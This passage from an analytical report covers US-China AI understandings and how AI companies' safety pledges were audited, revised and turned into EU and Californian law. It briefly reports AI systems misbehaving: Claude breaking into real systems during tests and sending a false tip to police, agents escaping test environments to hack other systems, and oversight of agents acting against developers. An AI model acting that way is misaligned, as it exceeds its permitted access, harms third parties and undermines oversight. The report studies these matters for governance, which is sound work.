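The channel for incidents could be tested first. Claude has already broken into real computer systems during security tests. If an American model did that to a Chinese power company, China might expect a call within hours, while the United States might see it as a matter for the company's lawyers. Bessent has alleged that "dangerous" Chinese models have been used in cyberattacks, and China might say that whoever downloaded the model was responsible. Without an agreed list of incidents, one government would see silence after any of these as a violation, while the other would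 see it as normal practice.

### Decline, or smaller deals between the states that matter

There is a good case that governments' commitments on AI have declined. In 2023 the United States and China both signed a declaration on catastrophic risk and another on military AI. By 2026 the only multilateral texts both would sign required very little. Governments never agreed on the thresholds promised in Seoul, a sentence on nuclear weapons was dropped from the military texts, and the latest promise exists only in American officials' statements about it. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. That broke no promise on AI, but it shows how little the understandings restrain the wider competition between the two countries.

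The opposite reading is that broad declarations were never going to restrain anyone, and that the two states with the most capable models have started to deal with each other directly. An agreement between them would cover more than four-fifths of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022. The rest is spread across all other countries, including the 45 that endorsed the A Coruña text. Two governments can also meet, raise complaints and revise a text far more easily than 85 can.

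Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University took a modest version of this view before the September summit, in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Sacks thought a formal agreement might be nearly impossible but also unnecessary at this stage, because the two presidents only had to "create political space by acknowledging AI poses risks to both countries". Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, also said the need for cooperation was growing. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, but cited analysts who valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

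This reading fits large models better than weapons. Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Turkey all make or use advanced military drones, and a deal between the United States and China would not bind any of them. The reading also depends on a smaller group accepting stricter rules, which has not happened so far. The thresholds that 27 countries and the EU promised in Seoul would have restricted developers more than anything the United States and China have since agreed to.

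The Incidents at Sea agreement shows that, to last, a narrow deal needs a signed text, violations that the victim notices at once, and a regular meeting to air complaints. The United States and China have the beginnings of such a meeting. They could supply the text by publishing the Shenzhen understanding in matching English and Chinese versions, and could agree on a list of incidents that each must report. Neither step would require inspectors or reveal military secrets, so the difficulty of verification would hardly explain a failure to take them before the two presidents next meet.

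## What became of AI companies' pledges

AI companies have promised governments more than governments have promised each other. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers agreed to work out shared thresholds for severe risk, while 16 companies agreed to set their own thresholds and to stop work on any model whose risks they could not keep below them. Most of the leading companies then published policies. Several have since made their promise to stop conditional on what their rivals do. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun turning other parts of the pledges into law.

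### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- test their models by attacking them, with help from outsiders (a practice called red-teaming)
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
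- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- reward people who report flaws
- develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- research risks to society
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies said they would keep to their pledges until laws covered the same issues. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then released, so it left out the chatbots people were already using. The White House set up no way to monitor the results.

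The Seoul commitments, which AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), were more specific and had a deadline. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on severe risks, by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai).

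In the framework, each company had to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe how it would keep its models below them. If no measure could keep a model below them, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies also promised to assign staff and resources to this work, to report publicly on their progress unless that would reveal sensitive information, and to explain how outsiders were involved in checking the work.

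The text lets each company set its own thresholds, so a company can reduce the chance of ever having to stop by setting them high. Companies' approaches also "may evolve in the future", provided that the companies publish their reasons. A company that weakens its policy and explains why can therefore argue that it has kept its word.

Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI signed just before the Paris summit, as MLex (2025) reported, which brought the total to 20.

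### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough audit of the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 for answers. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

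The sixteen companies scored about 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the US government.

A zero in this audit may mean that a company did nothing, or only that it published nothing. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish their actions, and companies have good reasons not to disclose how they guard their model weights. High scores can mislead too. The average for marking audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that make neither received full marks. The scores are therefore a better guide to how much outsiders could check than to how the companies behaved.

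The Seoul deadline produced a clearer result, because a company either published a framework or did not. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, shows that ten of the original sixteen signatories published one in some form, as did Nvidia and Magic. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing, nor had the later signatories MiniMax and 01.AI. At the end of the year, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted twelve companies with frameworks.

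The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen companies just after the deadline and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Meta and xAI were among the ten, although both had published policies. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

The most recent assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The next table lists each company's overall grade alongside what it had signed and published. The EU code in the fourth column covers general-purpose AI models and is separate from the code on marking AI content.

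| Company | Seoul commitments | Safety framework | EU code | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Published | Signed | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | Published | Signed | C |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Published | Signed | C |
| Meta | Signed | Published | Declined | D+ |
| Z.ai | Signed | Not published | No public position | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | Not published | No public position | D- |
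| xAI | Signed | Published | Safety chapter only | F |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Not published | No public position | F |
| Mistral | Signed | Not published | Signed | F |

Besides promises, the grades reflect factors such as test results, work for armed forces and protection for whistleblowers. They also depend on the reviewers, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that several are known for their concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls. These objections don't affect the middle columns. More than two years after Seoul, Mistral and Z.ai had still not published the document they promised, and Z.ai went on to release the weights of GLM-5.3, one of the best open models for hacking.

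### Publishing a policy and following it

There is much less evidence on whether companies follow their policies. At Bletchley in 2023, four leading developers agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not provided that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and xAI's as in progress. It relies mainly on what companies disclose and says it cannot verify their individual claims.

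The wording of the frameworks makes violations hard to identify even with good information. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest with 34%, Cohere's lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are not surprising, because those industries have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so lack of knowledge only partly explains the low scores.

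The frameworks' wording matters more for enforcement than their scores. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they discuss pausing development. If a framework says only that leaders may consider a pause, they comply even if they consider it briefly and carry on. Most frameworks also describe intolerable risks with words like "severe" that nobody can measure. At OpenAI, the company's leaders make all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards.

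The strongest argument for the policies is that they led to some safeguards. Anthropic's original policy required stricter protections once a model might help someone with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. The company developed filters to block requests for such help and activated the stricter protections in May 2025. In its own assessment, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with forcing this work forward.

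Anthropic also narrowed the standard that month. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company stopped requiring its security to withstand sophisticated insiders, or employees working for a foreign state. It said the models concerned did not warrant protection against them. That may be correct, but the company decided what the standard required, when it applied and whether its own security met it.

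### Three revisions

Google made its best-known pledge to the public and its own staff, not to a government. Its AI Principles of 2018 listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, but it removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and the Google executive James Manyika explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together, including on national security. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for international law. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, though Anthropic kept limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

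OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argues that such a release would raise the danger for everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer.

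Anthropic changed its pledge the most. In its first policy, published in September 2023, it promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops that promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

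Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that it was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Second, governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, it could not meet some of the later requirements alone. It cited a report in which RAND judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

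Anthropic has replaced the promise to pause with a report on the risks of its models, published every three to six months, and a list of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. It had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that already let the company lower its own safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The loss of the pause worried them at first, but they came to think the change was better than keeping a promise Anthropic would not have honoured. They also note that the company did not lower any protection already in place.

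Other companies explained their changes less. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework and found that xAI had changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced some measurable thresholds in its framework with vaguer ones. For example, a threshold for models that could double the pace of AI research relative to 2020–2024 became one for models that could substantially accelerate it. Neither company gave a clear reason for these changes, although the Seoul text requires one when a company changes its approach.

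### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's new policy both make caution depend on what competitors do. So does Google DeepMind's framework, which now lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make some catastrophe possible.

Stelling and colleagues cite researchers who fear that such clauses could lead companies to lower their standards together. A simple calculation shows how. Suppose that each new model may add a share m to the risk that rivals' models already pose. After n releases by different companies, the risk has grown by a factor of

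(1 + m)ⁿ.

If each release raises the risk by 10%, ten releases multiply it by 2.6, even though every company has followed its own rule and no single release looks reckless. Only a limit on the total risk would have stopped this growth, and the early policies promised such a limit.

The companies reply that a promise to stop alone may do more harm than good. If the most careful developer pauses and the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a company executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Dutch defence minister expressed the same worry about military AI.

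The argument is strong if rivals are close behind and would not respond to a pause. It also suits companies that would lose a lot of money by stopping. Williams and Freund add that a real pause might have persuaded governments that the danger was serious, while a published report is unlikely to do so. They also think that Anthropic, by its own reasoning, should press harder for regulation.

Anthropic's new policy still promises to delay a highly capable model in either of two cases. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it says it will hold its own back until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It says it will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker. The earlier policy started with strict safeguards and let the company relax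 them if competitors were lax, whereas the new one starts with less strict requirements and raises them only if competitors have shown that they are careful or Anthropic is well ahead.

Suppose two companies are each willing to be strict if the other is, but neither can see what the other is doing. Both will stay strict if each starts out strict and relaxes only on evidence that the other isn't, but neither will ever become strict if each waits for evidence first. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Conditional promises between companies therefore need verification, just as treaties between states do.

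By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they would support slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development. The Future of Life Institute notes that each would do so only if the other leading companies, including those in China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None had said what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to end it.

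### What regulators can now enforce

The EU can act without waiting for rivals to agree. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

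Providers can show that they comply by following the code of practice in the table. Those whose models pose systemic risks must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria, and must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on their severity. Meta declined to sign the code but is still subject to the law.

The first real test may be formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. In December 2026 Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open them, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the EU could regulate a model once it is on sale but not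 the experiments run before then.

The investigations could also discourage companies from being open about incidents. Regulators know about these incidents because the companies looked for them and published what they found. A company that expects to be fined for what it discloses has a reason to search less thoroughly, unless it expects a larger fine for hiding something.

California's SB 53 turns a company's own policy into a legal duty. Large developers must publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. The law largely lets companies decide what their frameworks promise, which gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document and keeps its more ambitious recommendations in its voluntary policy.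 The fine is also small compared with the EU's maximum, which is well over a thousand times larger for a company with €50 billion in turnover.

SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act sets a general limit of 72 hours. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body, so the legal duty goes beyond the company's written policies.

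But both laws define such incidents narrowly. They cover stolen weights or a loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, which took 81 days to become known, would probably not have qualified.

### Assessors inside the companies

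A regulator who reads a framework still has to find out whether the company follows it. In early 2026 METR tried one way to do this, by assessing the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes a removal.

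That autumn, two companies made such access more lasting. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

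This is a large improvement on reading public documents. An assessor with an employee's access might notice that a team had skipped a test, or that leaders had overruled a warning. Anthropic compares its visitors to the examiners whom regulators place in banks. But these assessors are less independent than bank examiners, because Anthropic and OpenAI chose them, while a bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave. METR also discloses that the companies it works with give it free access to their models for its research. An assessor who depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish something that would end it.

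The arrangements cover only two companies, which already scored highest in the index. No similar arrangements are known at xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, which received the lowest grades.

### Slowing down together

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require much of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside every leading developer. Under his plan, governments could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The Axios article *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the leading companies shape the rules in their favour.

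The waiting period would solve the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping its promise to pause, since every developer under the law would have to wait at the same time. But an American law would not bind Chinese developers, and the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind. One wait of 60 to 90 days would use up most of that lead, so the plan depends on China accepting something similar or on export controls slowing its developers.

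Companies could try to agree on a slowdown among themselves, but competition law is an obstacle. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. Amodei had already asked the US government for a narrow exemption for talks on safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

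Whatever the court decides, the suit shows a problem with pledges that depend on what rivals do. A company that will slow down only if its competitors do has to find out what they intend, and asking them may look like collusion. A government can set the same limit for every company without that risk.

### Did the pledges prepare the way for law?

Defenders of voluntary commitments expect governments to copy the wording into binding rules, and this has happened. Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. The Seoul commitments made such policies the industry standard, and SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code all now require them. Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for all three. Legislators could see that companies were able to write these policies, so it was harder for the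 companies to call the requirement impractical.

The argument that pledges delayed legislation is weaker but has some support. The White House commitments were meant to last until legislation replaced them, and three years later the most important American rules came from states. In 2023 Altman urged the Senate to license powerful AI systems. By 2025 he was telling lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, as the Future of Life Institute records. Pledges may have made it easier for Congress to wait, but Congress is often slow to regulate technology, and nobody can show that it would have acted sooner without them. The White House and Seoul commitments cannot have delayed European legislation much, because the Commission had already proposed the AI Act in 2021.

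The pledges helped more than they hindered, but mainly with rules on disclosure. Companies were willing to write policies, publish test results and report incidents, and California and New York have made these duties binding. The promise to stop would have cost companies the most. Four of the leading companies have weakened it, and SB 53 does not set a point at which a developer must stop. Amodei's proposal to let governments block risky training would set one if a legislature adopted it.
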